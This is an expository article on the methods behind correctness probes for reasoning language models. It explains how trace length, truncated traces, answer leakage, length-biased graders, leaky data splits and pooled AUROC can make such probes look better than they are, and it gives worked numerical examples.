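# Trace length and surface-feature baselines for predicting whether a reasoning model's answer is correct

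## What correctness probes measure and why trace length matters

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 were early examples. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model writes its working between two special markers and puts the answer after the second. A trace is the working from one attempt at one question, and it can run from a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to tens of thousands.

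A model's two attempts at the same question rarely match. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A small early difference can therefore change the rest of the reasoning. Researchers use this variation by sampling several attempts per question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, sampled four, and on some questions one attempt was right while another was wrong.

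Without an answer key, one way to judge which attempts to trust is to examine the model's internal activations. To produce a token, the model passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer revises the list. The list at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. In Kirin's model, it has 2,048 entries, which people can't interpret by eye. A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses hidden states to predict whether the final answer is correct.

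### Training a probe

The usual recipe is short.

1. Collect traces. Run the model on some hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, once or several times each, and keep the text.
2. Label the attempts. Compare each final answer with the reference and write down 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
3. Choose a token and a layer, and record the hidden state found there in every attempt. The last token before the answer is a natural choice. Kirin averages over many tokens and joins several layers instead, which gives 24,576 numbers per attempt.
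4. Fit a logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability: p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). Fitting means finding weights w that push p up for correct attempts and down for wrong ones, normally with a penalty on large weights.
5. Score held-out questions. Freeze the weights and apply them to attempts at questions that played no part in the fitting. With more weights than attempts, a regression can reproduce almost any set of labels it has already seen, so only the held-out scores count.

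Fitting the regression does not change the language model. The regression finds one direction in the space of hidden states along which correct attempts tend to lie towards one end and wrong attempts towards the other. The method does not favour a deep difference between the two groups over a trivial one.

The standard metric is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It equals the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt in which the correct attempt scores higher, with ties counted as half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here is an invented example with four attempts.

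| Attempt | Answer | Probe score | Trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | 2,100 |
| B | correct | 0.4 | 5,200 |
| C | wrong | 0.6 | 4,000 |
| D | wrong | 0.2 | 9,500 |

There are four pairs. A scores higher than C and D, and B scores higher than D but lower than C, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Only the order of the scores matters, so the AUROC would be the same if the probe had given 0.09, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.02.

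Ranking the attempts by length alone, shortest first, gives the order A, C, B, D. This is the same order the probe gave, and the AUROC is again 0.75.

### The claim that models know when they are right

Published scores for correctness probes are often high, ranging from 0.79 to 0.95 according to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026). Many authors take such scores as evidence that the model has some internal sense of whether it is succeeding. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an influential statement of this view.

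Zhang and colleagues' probe predicts whether intermediate answers are correct. A reasoning model often reaches an answer, rechecks it, and tries another route, so one trace can contain several candidate answers. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer in each chunk and checked it against the reference answer. The probe's input was the reasoning model's last-layer hidden state at the chunk's last token. The researchers allowed the probe a small extra layer, but selected a plain linear probe for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

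For an 8-billion-parameter model, AUROC on held-out problems was 0.82 on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), 0.84 on MATH (competition problems) and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, AUROC was above 0.9 on AIME, a harder mathematics contest, though that test set had only 104 chunks from 25 problems. Hidden states from the middle of a chunk, before the model had written the answer, were also somewhat predictive of correctness.

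The authors then stopped the 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, this cut the number of generated tokens by about 24%, and accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for the full traces. They concluded that reasoning models encode information about whether their answers are correct but fail to use it.

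*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 from the hidden state at the first reasoning step alone, and describes the model as one that "knows" from that step whether its reasoning will succeed. A classifier trained on the words of the first step scored 0.197 lower. The comparison is uneven because the hidden state also reflects the question, while the text classifier was given only the step. Differences in question difficulty could therefore produce the same gap.

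Zhang and colleagues do not report how their probe's AUROC compares with that of trace length or word counts. The probe may well detect correctness, but their scores can't show how much of its ranking a token count would have reproduced.

### What else a probe can pick up

A surface feature is anything one can measure without hidden states, such as trace length, the number of times "wait" appears, or the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. Several of these differ between correct and wrong attempts.

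Trace length is the most obvious surface feature. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for correct answers across all four benchmarks, although the two distributions overlap a good deal. Part of the reason is that reasoning models tend to write more on harder questions, as Sheng and colleagues note, and they also get those questions wrong more often.

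The evidence for hedging words, which express doubt, is weaker. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) held length fixed and found that hedging was denser in wrong attempts than in correct ones on one set of tasks. On a second set, the estimated difference was in the same direction but far too noisy to support a conclusion. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracked how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens during a trace, and found that the resulting profile strongly predicted whether the final answer was correct.

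These features can affect a probe because hidden states encode them, and for length the evidence is direct. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether a linear probe could predict how far along a trace a given token lies. They used three small reasoning models to generate one trace each for about 25,000 mathematics questions. For a token at position k in a trace of m tokens, they computed the fraction k/m and sorted it into one of ten equal bins. They then trained the probe to predict the bin from the hidden state at that token. The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 10% for random guessing.

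On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which were excluded from training, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%. This is roughly what one would expect if the probe relied on absolute position and a typical trace length. Token 8,000 is halfway through a 16,000-token trace but only a quarter of the way through a 32,000-token one, and a probe that uses only position can't distinguish the two. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that their result may partly reflect token position and expected length rather than a deeper representation of progress. Their comparisons support this caution. On benchmark traces under 16,000 tokens from one of the models, the best probe missed the true position by 15.7 percentage points on average, while dividing the current position by the dataset's mean trace length missed by 18.5.

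Hidden states also carry information about how long a trace will become. Sheng and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model had written any of it. The predicted number of reasoning tokens correlated with the actual number at above 0.8 across a range of models. Reading every trace at the same early token therefore makes position equal for all attempts but does not remove length, because a probe can still read the expected length from the hidden state.

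In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) found something similar during generation. A linear probe estimated the number of remaining tokens better than a constant guess in all 20 model-dataset combinations they report. When the model wrote "Wait", the estimate rose by about 73 tokens on average, compared with a drop of 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere. The 73-token average comes from 55 occurrences in one model, and the probe might be reacting to the word itself. Outputs were capped at 1,024 tokens, so these results are weaker evidence about very long traces than Sheng and colleagues' results.

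In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a model number its steps and read the hidden state just before each step began. A linear classifier identified the first step with over 99% accuracy at every layer. Logistic regressions on the same kind of hidden states, taken late in the solution, predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.87. If wrong solutions have more steps than correct ones, these regressions could be using information about step position to predict correctness.

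A correctness probe can be misleading if some direction u in the hidden states tracks trace length, so that u·h rises as the trace gets longer. Logistic regression can set its weights to a negative multiple of u, which makes the probe's score fall as length grows. The probe then ranks attempts exactly as a token counter would and has the same AUROC, even if the hidden states contain no information about errors. In that case, the last two columns of the four-attempt table would agree because the probe tracks length, not by coincidence.

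A real probe probably mixes length with difficulty, wording and perhaps something more interesting, in proportions that its weights don't reveal. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that length, answer form and problem difficulty all predict the label, so a probe can score well using only these. Their probe reached 0.81, while a classifier using only features of the text reached 0.77 to 0.78.

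### Usefulness and hidden knowledge

Zhang and colleagues make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the probe saves tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. The second is that the model encodes information about its own correctness that it does not use.

A predictor can be useful regardless of why it works. If long traces are usually wrong, a probe that detects length will flag wrong answers, and a system that discards or retries the flagged attempts will do better. The important comparison is with the simplest alternative. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that stops after a fixed number of chunks, and at similar token use the probe was up to five percentage points more accurate, so it was using more than the chunk count. It could still have been responding to difficulty, or to how long and hesitant the chunks were.

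Hidden knowledge is a stricter standard because it requires the hidden states to contain information about correctness that the output does not reveal. *Inside-Out* (2025) proposes a formal definition for factual questions, which contrasts a model's internal knowledge with its external, or observable, knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) test for a related idea, privileged knowledge, which is internal information about correctness that outside observers lack. They trained one probe on the model's own hidden states and another on a different model's hidden states for the same question. In mathematics, the two probes performed about equally well. On factual questions, the probe trained on the model's own states had a small advantage, which was clear only where one model answered correctly and the other did not. Both probes used hidden states from the question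 alone, so the results do not show what a trace might add.

Whether a probe reveals knowledge missing from a model's output depends on whether "output" means only the text or also the token probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered yes every time, and half of those answers were wrong. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token separated them at 0.89 without a probe. Most of the knowledge was therefore visible in the token probabilities, though not in the text. In the more usual setting, where the model writes out its own answer, ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat the hidden-state probes.

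A probe that reads only length passes the test of usefulness only if we ignore the fact that tokens can be counted without a probe. It fails the test of hidden knowledge because anyone who has the trace can see its length. Even when a probe passes the second test, the model may not use the information the probe extracts. Kirin and Merzouk and colleagues both decline to infer from their own results that the model uses it.

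The results of the two tests can also differ in the opposite direction. On Kirin's logic task, the probe read the first 48 tokens of a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question and scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, so it was picking up more than the question's difficulty. But once several attempts at a question had finished, adding the probe to a check of how far their answers agreed did not measurably improve the decision about when to withhold an answer.

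## Preparing the traces, labels and data splits

Before training a probe, a researcher has to decide how many tokens the model may write, what counts as a correct answer, where in the trace to read the hidden states, and which attempts to hold out. Each choice can create a link between length and correctness that has little to do with the model's reasoning, or hide a real one.

### Token limits and unfinished traces

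Every run has a token limit, after which the software stops the model. The answer comes last, so a trace that hits the limit usually has no answer, and many grading scripts mark a missing answer wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training reasoning models, attributes the problem to limits that people copy from setups for non-reasoning models, where they were high enough.

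Kirin had this problem on GSM8K. When the token limit was raised from the original 224 to 448, the share of answers marked correct rose from 60.6% to 94.2%. The second figure excludes answers that the script couldn't parse, but that explains little of the gap. Of 2,400 answers to 600 problems, the original protocol marked 747 correct answers as wrong, about four in five of its "wrong" labels. A probe could do well on those labels just by predicting which solutions would run past 224 tokens.

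It is easy to work out what this does to a length comparison. Every cut-off trace has the maximum length, so a predictor that ranks short traces first wins every pair of a correct trace and a cut-off one. Suppose cut-offs make up a share q of the wrong labels, and length has an AUROC of A among the traces that finished. Over all traces, length then has

AUROC = (1 − q)·A + q.

If length is useless among finished traces (A = 0.5) and half of the wrong labels are cut-offs, the result is 0.75.

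Cut-offs also tend to be more common on hard questions. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a small model solving logic puzzles with a 4,096-token limit hit the limit on 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. Much higher limits reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) allowed 32,768 tokens. Under 1% of traces hit that limit on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, but on the harder AIME problems the rate for the four reasoning models was 7% to 11%. A single truncation rate for both datasets would hide this difference, so it makes sense to report one for each dataset.

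Whether a higher token limit helps depends on the model. Bulut gave two small models fresh attempts at problems they could not solve almost immediately. As the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, one model went from solving none of its problems to solving 79%, while the other stayed at 10% to 12%. So at the lowest limit, the first model was mostly marked wrong because it had not finished, and the second because it could not solve the problems.

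*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that models can end their output before they close the reasoning block. One fine-tuned model did this on 78.9% of GSM8K questions, and none of those responses reached the token limit. Raising the limit can't fix that, so the data should include the reason each attempt stopped.

Some traces will remain unfinished even when the limit is as high as the budget allows, and researchers handle them in different ways. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, keeps truncated responses in the denominator and gives them no credit. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) puts over-limit trials in a separate category but counts unparseable answers as incorrect.

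Counting unfinished traces as wrong is reasonable for judging a product, because a user who gets no answer is no better off than one who gets a wrong answer. It is a poor choice for testing whether hidden states contain information about correctness, because anyone can see that a trace is unfinished without a probe. On Kirin's logic task, hidden states predicted which answers would be unparseable with an AUROC of 0.713, so if the labels count unparseable answers as wrong, part of a probe's score could come from predicting unparseable answers.

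Kirin's test of picking one answer out of four shows how large that part can be. The test used 39 held-out questions, each with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, and counted unparseable answers as incorrect. Random choice would have picked a correct answer for 23 questions. The probe picked one for 34, and a selector that used only length, the presence of a final-answer line and whether the answer hit the limit picked one for 35. At least one answer was unparseable for 34 of the 39 questions, and for 26 of those, avoiding unparseable answers guaranteed a correct pick. Kirin then built a second pool by resampling until every question had four parseable answers, without checking whether they were correct.

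Dropping unfinished traces removes the longest attempts, mostly at hard questions, so it can hide a real length effect. It can also shrink the data a great deal. About a quarter of the answers on Kirin's first logic set were unparseable, and for a second version of the model more than half were. Results on the remaining traces apply only to attempts that finish.

It makes sense to report results both with and without unfinished traces. When they are included, the baseline should have a flag for traces that hit the length limit. If the probe beats the baseline only when unfinished traces are included and the flag is left out, it is probably detecting which traces are unfinished.

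One can also make the model answer from its unfinished trace. This often works, because models tend to settle on an answer well before they stop writing. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing 67.4% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by only 8.6%. But *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) warns that writing the answer again can change whether it is correct, even when the model keeps its full trace. If some attempts get a forced answer, the finished ones should get one by the same procedure.

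### Answers stated before the cut

A probe applied after the model has stated its answer may be checking that answer rather than forecasting whether it will be correct. Checking can be useful, but it does not show that correctness can be forecast. Researchers who want a forecast therefore cut the trace before the answer and use only the hidden states up to that point.

Cutting a trace at the final-answer line can leave the answer in the remaining text. Earlier versions of Kirin's paper cut there, but Kirin later audited 1,557 parseable answers to logic questions and found that 871 (56%) stated the correct conclusion before the cut. The model would write something like "therefore, the statement is True" and then repeat it on the answer line. For 451 of 503 questions, at least one answer stated the correct conclusion before the cut. The model also often wrote an empty "FINAL ANSWER:" template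 before it began to reason, so the cut removed the reasoning along with the answer.

*How Language Models Fail* (2026) makes a similar cut for another purpose. It drops everything after the final-answer marker so that rambling after the answer does not inflate its uncertainty measures. This removes the text after the answer, but the text before the marker still varies in length and may already contain the conclusion.

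Kirin's GSM8K cut had a worse fault: the amount of text the probe received depended on the label it was supposed to predict. To keep the answer out of the text, the cut was made at the reference number if that appeared before the final-answer marker, and at the marker otherwise. A correct solution normally contains the reference number, often in the working, so the cut would tend to fall early. A wrong solution may never contain it, in which case the text would run to the marker. Length features had an AUROC of 0.687 on that data, and both the cut and the 224-token limit may have contributed to it.

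For the new tests, Kirin chose where to cut the answers using a rule that was fixed in advance and uses no labels. A detector searches each answer for a stated conclusion, such as an option after the marker, "the answer is C" or a boxed answer. It ignores repeated lists of the options and empty templates. The cut is the longest tested prefix at which at least 75% of the training answers have not yet stated a conclusion. This gave a cut of 48 tokens on the logic task and 96 on GSM8K. Kirin excluded answers that state a conclusion before the cut, and also read 20 of the training prefixes by hand and found no stated conclusions.

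Even so, the detector missed one format, a bold "Final Answer" heading, which let 15 answers through on the first logic set. Excluding them barely changed the result. The hand check was more informative for the second version of the model, where the rule gave a cut of 32 tokens. In most of the prefixes Kirin read there, the model was still inventing extra options for the multiple-choice list rather than reasoning.

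Cutting every trace at a fixed token count gives all attempts the same length, but Sheng and colleagues' result implies that the hidden states may still encode the expected length of the whole trace.

The rule for choosing which answer to grade should also be fixed before seeing the results. Kirin's model often kept writing after it had answered, sometimes giving a second answer, and the original script graded the last one. Grading the first instead changed only 77 of 1,745 labels. Because the data contained so few wrong answers, this lowered the AUROC of a fine-tuned text classifier from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose from 0.758 to 0.777. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing these results could conclude either that the probe beats the text classifier or that it doesn't.

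### Keeping each question on one side of the split

All attempts at a question should go in the same split. Suppose a model fails a question four times and three of those attempts are in the training data. A probe can learn to recognise the question and give it a low score. It will then score the held-out fourth attempt correctly without having learned anything about errors. The same rule applies to the inner splits used to choose the number of components or the penalty on large weights.

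Splitting by attempt leaves almost every held-out trace sharing a question with a training trace. With four attempts per question and 30% of attempts held out at random, the probability that a held-out attempt's other three are also held out is only 0.3³, or 2.7%. Subhnil and colleagues deliberately split 144,000 traces this way, nearly all of them in groups of four, and found that 97.6% of the held-out traces shared a question with a training trace. They compared the results with those of a proper split by question.

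| Estimate | Split by question | Split by trace |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, 4-billion-parameter model | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| AUROC, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.809 | 0.817 |
| Gap in missed errors, 4-billion-parameter model | 0.037 | 0.085 |
| Gap in missed errors, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The gap in the last two rows is how much more often the probe misses errors in one kind of wrong trace than in another, after controlling for length, difficulty and two other variables. The probe misses an error when it rates the wrong answer as at least 50% likely to be correct. In the first kind of trace, the model could still have reached the right answer until some step partway through, and in the second it could have done so until the end.

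The leak more than doubled the gap in the smaller model, even though it looks harmless from AUROC alone. Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand that only a gap above 0.08 would count as an effect, so the faulty split would have made a result that failed this test appear to pass.

A leak can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset that stores two versions of each example with opposite labels. When a random split put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe's accuracy was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping both versions of each example in the same split raised it to 0.56. Questions with both correct and wrong attempts carry the same risk, because a held-out correct attempt may closely resemble a wrong one from the training set.

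Splitting by question works only if the question identifiers are correct. In the dataset Kirin used for ranking candidate answers, 195 mathematics items had identifiers that clashed across subjects, and some ended up on both sides of the split. Kirin reported an accuracy of 0.669 on that split, but without those items it is 0.627. It also helps to fix which fold each question goes in, for example with a hash of the question, because the standard routine Kirin used breaks ties between equally sized groups in a way that no random seed controls. Across 31 tie orders, the gain from adding hidden states to one baseline ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and its 95% interval excluded zero in only 16 of them.

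*The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes some quick audits. One is to shuffle the labels and check that the score falls to chance. Another is to corrupt the reference answers and check that the input features stay exactly the same. The second would have caught the flaw in Kirin's GSM8K cut, because a different reference number would have moved the cut. The first can be harder to interpret. Kirin's ranking probes scored 0.33 to 0.42 on shuffled labels, where chance was 0.28. Kirin could not find out why, so Kirin compared each probe with its own shuffled version.

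### Graders that favour short answers

A human or automated grader has to judge whether free-text answers match the reference, and that judgement may depend on length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) work out how such a dependence affects AUROC in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*.

They begin with a grader whose mistakes are unrelated to the score under test. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the true AUROC is A, their formula simplifies to

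measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1).

With a and b both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of methods stays the same, apart from sampling noise, as long as a + b is above 1.

This no longer holds when the grader's mistakes and the score share a cause. Suppose there are 100 answers, half short and half long, with 30 correct answers in each half. Length doesn't predict correctness here, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks 10 of the long correct answers wrong because of their extra words, the short half has 30 answers marked correct and 20 marked wrong, while the long half has 20 marked correct and 30 marked wrong. Ranking short answers first then gives an AUROC of 0.60. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise without removing the error. The same grading mistakes raise the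 AUROC of any probe that picks up length and favours short answers, and lower the AUROC of a method that favours long ones.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders on four question-answering datasets and four models. Answer length alone was competitive with proper methods when the graders used word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when a language model was the judge. One common overlap measure, ROUGE-L F1, gives a correct answer a lower score if it contains extra words. On 450 answers that people had also graded, the language-model judges agreed best with the human verdicts and depended least on length. The answers were single sentences, so the size of the bias may not carry over to long traces, but the argument does not depend on the task.

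Exact-answer checking avoids the problem when the answer has few acceptable forms, such as a number or an option letter. The script compares only the final answer with the reference, so a wordy trace can't lower the mark. Length can still bias the labels during answer extraction if the script misses answers in long traces or takes the last of several. Zhang and colleagues used a second language model to extract and check the intermediate answers, which would introduce the same kind of bias if that model made more mistakes on long chunks.

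Exact checking makes other mistakes too. Subhnil and colleagues found that their stored labels counted "true" as wrong when the reference was "yes", and mishandled true-or-false questions whose reference was a letter. Correcting these labels changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.004. The stored labels also counted unparsed answers as wrong, which affected at least 2,853 traces from the smaller model and 2,994 from the larger.

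Other estimates were more sensitive to doubtful labels. The same authors trained a separate classifier to sort wrong traces by type of failure. When they removed the questions with doubtful labels, the classifier's lead over the best baseline that didn't use hidden states rose from 0.055 to 0.083 for the larger model. They could not tell whether the doubtful labels had been helping the baseline or the remaining questions suited it less.

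Proofs and other open-ended answers may require a language-model judge. Santilli and colleagues recommend first checking the judge against human labels, and they warn against using the same model as both the judge and part of the method under test. Comparing the judge's error rates on short and long answers is also worthwhile.

### How many attempts to sample

The cleanest way to control for question difficulty is to compare correct and wrong attempts at the same question. Bulut points out that this is impossible in a dataset with one attempt per question. With several attempts, it is possible only for mixed questions, which have at least one correct and one wrong attempt. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both outcomes is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

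| Attempts per question | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 32% | 10% |
| 4 | 88% | 59% | 19% |
| 8 | 99% | 83% | 34% |
| 16 | over 99% | 97% | 56% |

Real yields are lower because errors cluster on a few hard questions. Kirin's model got 94.6% of its parseable GSM8K answers right. If every problem had been equally hard, four attempts at each of 2,000 problems would have given about 400 mixed problems, meaning ones with both right and wrong answers. Kirin got 93, and dropping attempts that answered early explains only part of the shortfall. Four attempts at each of 1,164 logic questions gave 130 mixed questions with one version of the model and 74 with the other.

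The within-question result was clearly different from chance only in the set of 130, though the effect may also have been weaker in the other two sets. Detecting a moderate effect therefore requires at least a hundred mixed questions, and a subtle one requires several times as many. Four attempts per question are enough when the model succeeds about half the time. When it is right nine times in ten, eight or more attempts make sense, but it is usually better to use the compute on harder questions, provided the model can finish them within the token limit.

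A small pilot can estimate the yield before the main run, but four attempts per question are too few to label individual questions as easy or hard. Bulut calculates that a question with a true success rate of 50% has a 31% chance of at least three successes in four attempts. Kirin set minimum counts before looking at any results, including 30 wrong held-out answers for comparisons across questions and 60 mixed questions for the test on the second version of the model. The first GSM8K run at a fixed cut had only 21 wrong held-out answers, so Kirin generated the 2,000-problem set.

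## Choosing an evaluation metric

Most published probe scores are AUROCs pooled across questions. AUROC measures how often a probe scores a correct attempt above an incorrect one, and in a pooled AUROC most of these pairs come from different questions. A probe can rank such a pair correctly by recognising which question is harder, without detecting anything about how either attempt went. Several other common metrics have the same weakness, so researchers need to decide what they are claiming before they choose a metric.

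### Splitting AUROC by question

Bulut separates the two ways of winning by counting pairs. Suppose a dataset has S pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt at the same question, and D pairs whose attempts come from different questions. Let W be the share of same-question pairs in which the correct attempt scores higher, with ties counting half, and let B be the corresponding share for different-question pairs. The score then wins S·W + D·B of the S + D pairs. Dividing by S + D, and writing λ for S/(S + D), gives

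pooled AUROC = λ·W + (1 − λ)·B.

W is the within-question AUROC, B is the between-question AUROC, and λ is the share of correct-wrong pairs that come from the same question.

A question-only baseline gives every attempt at a question the same score, so every same-question pair is a tie and the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well the baseline predicts difficulty. With only one attempt per question, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC equals the between-question AUROC. Even a high value can't show by itself that a probe has learned anything about the attempt, so the only option is to check whether the probe improves on a question-only baseline.

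Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of two questions. On question A, three attempts are correct, and every trace is 2,000 tokens long. On question B, one attempt is correct, and every trace is 8,000 tokens long. The score being tested ranks shorter traces higher.

| Correct attempt from | Wrong attempt from | Pairs | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1.5 (all ties) |
| B | B | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1.5 (all ties) |
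| A | B | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 |
| B | A | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| All | All | 16 | 12 |

The pooled AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75. In six of the 16 pairs, both attempts are at the same question, so λ is 6/16. The within-question AUROC is 3/6 = 0.50, the between-question AUROC is 9/10 = 0.90, and the formula gives 6/16 × 0.50 + 10/16 × 0.90 = 0.75. Someone who saw only the 0.75 might choose the shortest of several attempts at a question, which would not help in this data.

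λ is unusually large here because there are only two questions. If each of Q questions has the same number of attempts, λ can't exceed 1/Q, and it is smaller still when the questions differ in difficulty. With 200 questions, at most 0.5% of the pairs come from the same question. Sampling more attempts makes the within-question AUROC more precise, but it can't lift λ above that ceiling.

A pooled AUROC can hide how poorly a score ranks responses to the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled 512 responses per question from five reasoning models on two years of AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. One of their certainty scores is the gap in log-probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the response. They compared pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. Averaged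 over all combinations of model and dataset, the correct response had the higher score in 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the different-question figure because 99.05% of the pairs were from different questions. Even if the score had ranked responses to the same question perfectly, the pooled AUROC would have risen only to about 0.803, assuming the ranking between questions stayed the same.

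For Gemma 4-26B, one of the five models, the same score had a pooled AUROC of 0.763 but a same-question figure of 0.498, so it did no better than chance at telling a correct attempt from an incorrect one on the same question. A paper that reported only the pooled AUROC would have made the score look like a fairly good predictor.

A probe can get a high between-question AUROC either by detecting only question difficulty or by detecting errors directly, so a high score doesn't show which it does. Within-question AUROC holds the question fixed but not the trace, so a probe can still score above 0.5 because wrong attempts at a question tend to be longer. Reports should therefore give the within-question AUROC of trace length alongside the probe's.

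### Weighting the questions

A within-question AUROC combines the results from many questions, and researchers do this in at least three ways. Each amounts to a different way of drawing a pair at random:

- Equal weighting: draw a question, then a correct and a wrong attempt at it. Zhou and colleagues use this for their main results.
- Pair weighting: draw from all same-question pairs at once. This is the version in Bulut's formula.
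- Failure weighting: draw a wrong attempt, then a correct attempt at the same question. Bulut chose this version in advance for the main within-question test.

The difference is easy to underestimate. Suppose there are three questions with 16 attempts each.

| Correct / wrong attempts | Equal weight | Pair weight | Failure weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 / 1 | 33% | 16% | 4% |
| 8 / 8 | 33% | 68% | 33% |
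| 1 / 15 | 33% | 16% | 63% |

Pair weighting gives the most weight to questions the model gets right about half the time, and failure weighting gives the most weight to the hardest questions. If a probe works only on easy questions with rare failures, equal weighting will show a moderate effect and failure weighting almost none. Something like this happened in Bulut's data, where the three questions with clearly detectable failures held only 84 of 2,178 failures. On the same responses, Zhou and colleagues' score had a within-question AUROC of 0.615 with equal weights and 0.583 with pair weights.

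Medical statisticians faced this problem earlier, with patients in place of attempts and medical centres in place of questions. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) tested a model that predicts death after brain injury on 2,081 patients from 35 European centres. They measured how well it separates patients who die from those who survive within each centre, since that is where doctors decide whom to treat. This within-centre discrimination was 0.75 when every centre counted equally and 0.84 when they weighted centres by the precision of their estimates. A few large centres accounted for much of the difference.

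van Klaveren and colleagues recommend a random-effects analysis, which assumes that the true value varies from centre to centre and estimates the spread as well as the average. Theirs gave a mean of 0.77 and predicted that a new centre would fall somewhere between 0.60 and 0.95. The method needs a usable estimate from each group, which is a lot to ask of most probe datasets. With four attempts, a mixed question has only three or four pairs, and its own AUROC will often be 0 or 1 by luck. With dozens of attempts per question the method becomes practical, and the spread is worth reporting because an average of 0.55 could mean a weak signal everywhere or a strong one on a few questions.

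Equal weighting is probably the easiest to interpret for a general claim about a probe. Failure weighting suits a system meant to catch wrong answers, and pair weighting is needed to check the decomposition. The most important thing is to choose one weighting before seeing the results and report the others alongside it.

The treatment of ties also needs checking. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) defines a pair-weighted measure called Within-Question Discrimination, and its printed formula gives no credit for ties. A score that depends only on the question gives every attempt at that question the same value, so it would get 0 instead of 0.5. This makes little difference to a probe with finely graded scores, but it could make a backtracking count look worse than chance, because many attempts share the same count.

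### Questions with only one outcome

Within-question AUROC uses only mixed questions, meaning those a model answers correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 865 of 1,290 model-question pairs were mixed, so the metric excludes about a third of the pairs.

Within-question AUROC covers only mixed questions, which the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. It therefore excludes questions the model always gets wrong, where a warning would be most valuable. A probe could reliably flag those questions or miss them all without changing the score. The set of mixed questions also differs between models, which alone can make their within-question AUROCs differ. Kirin could not rule this out when comparing two versions of the same model.

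Dropping questions whose answers are all correct or all incorrect also makes it hard to compare within-question and between-question AUROC fairly. For the between-question figure, Zhou and colleagues measured how often, of two questions with different success rates, the one with the higher rate also had the higher average certainty. This was 0.740 on all questions, well above the within-question AUROC of 0.615. When they kept only questions with both correct and incorrect answers, it fell to 0.666, and the 95% interval for the remaining gap included zero. So a good part of the apparent advantage came from very easy and very hard questions that the within-question figure excluded.

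### Why the leave-one-out pass rate scores zero

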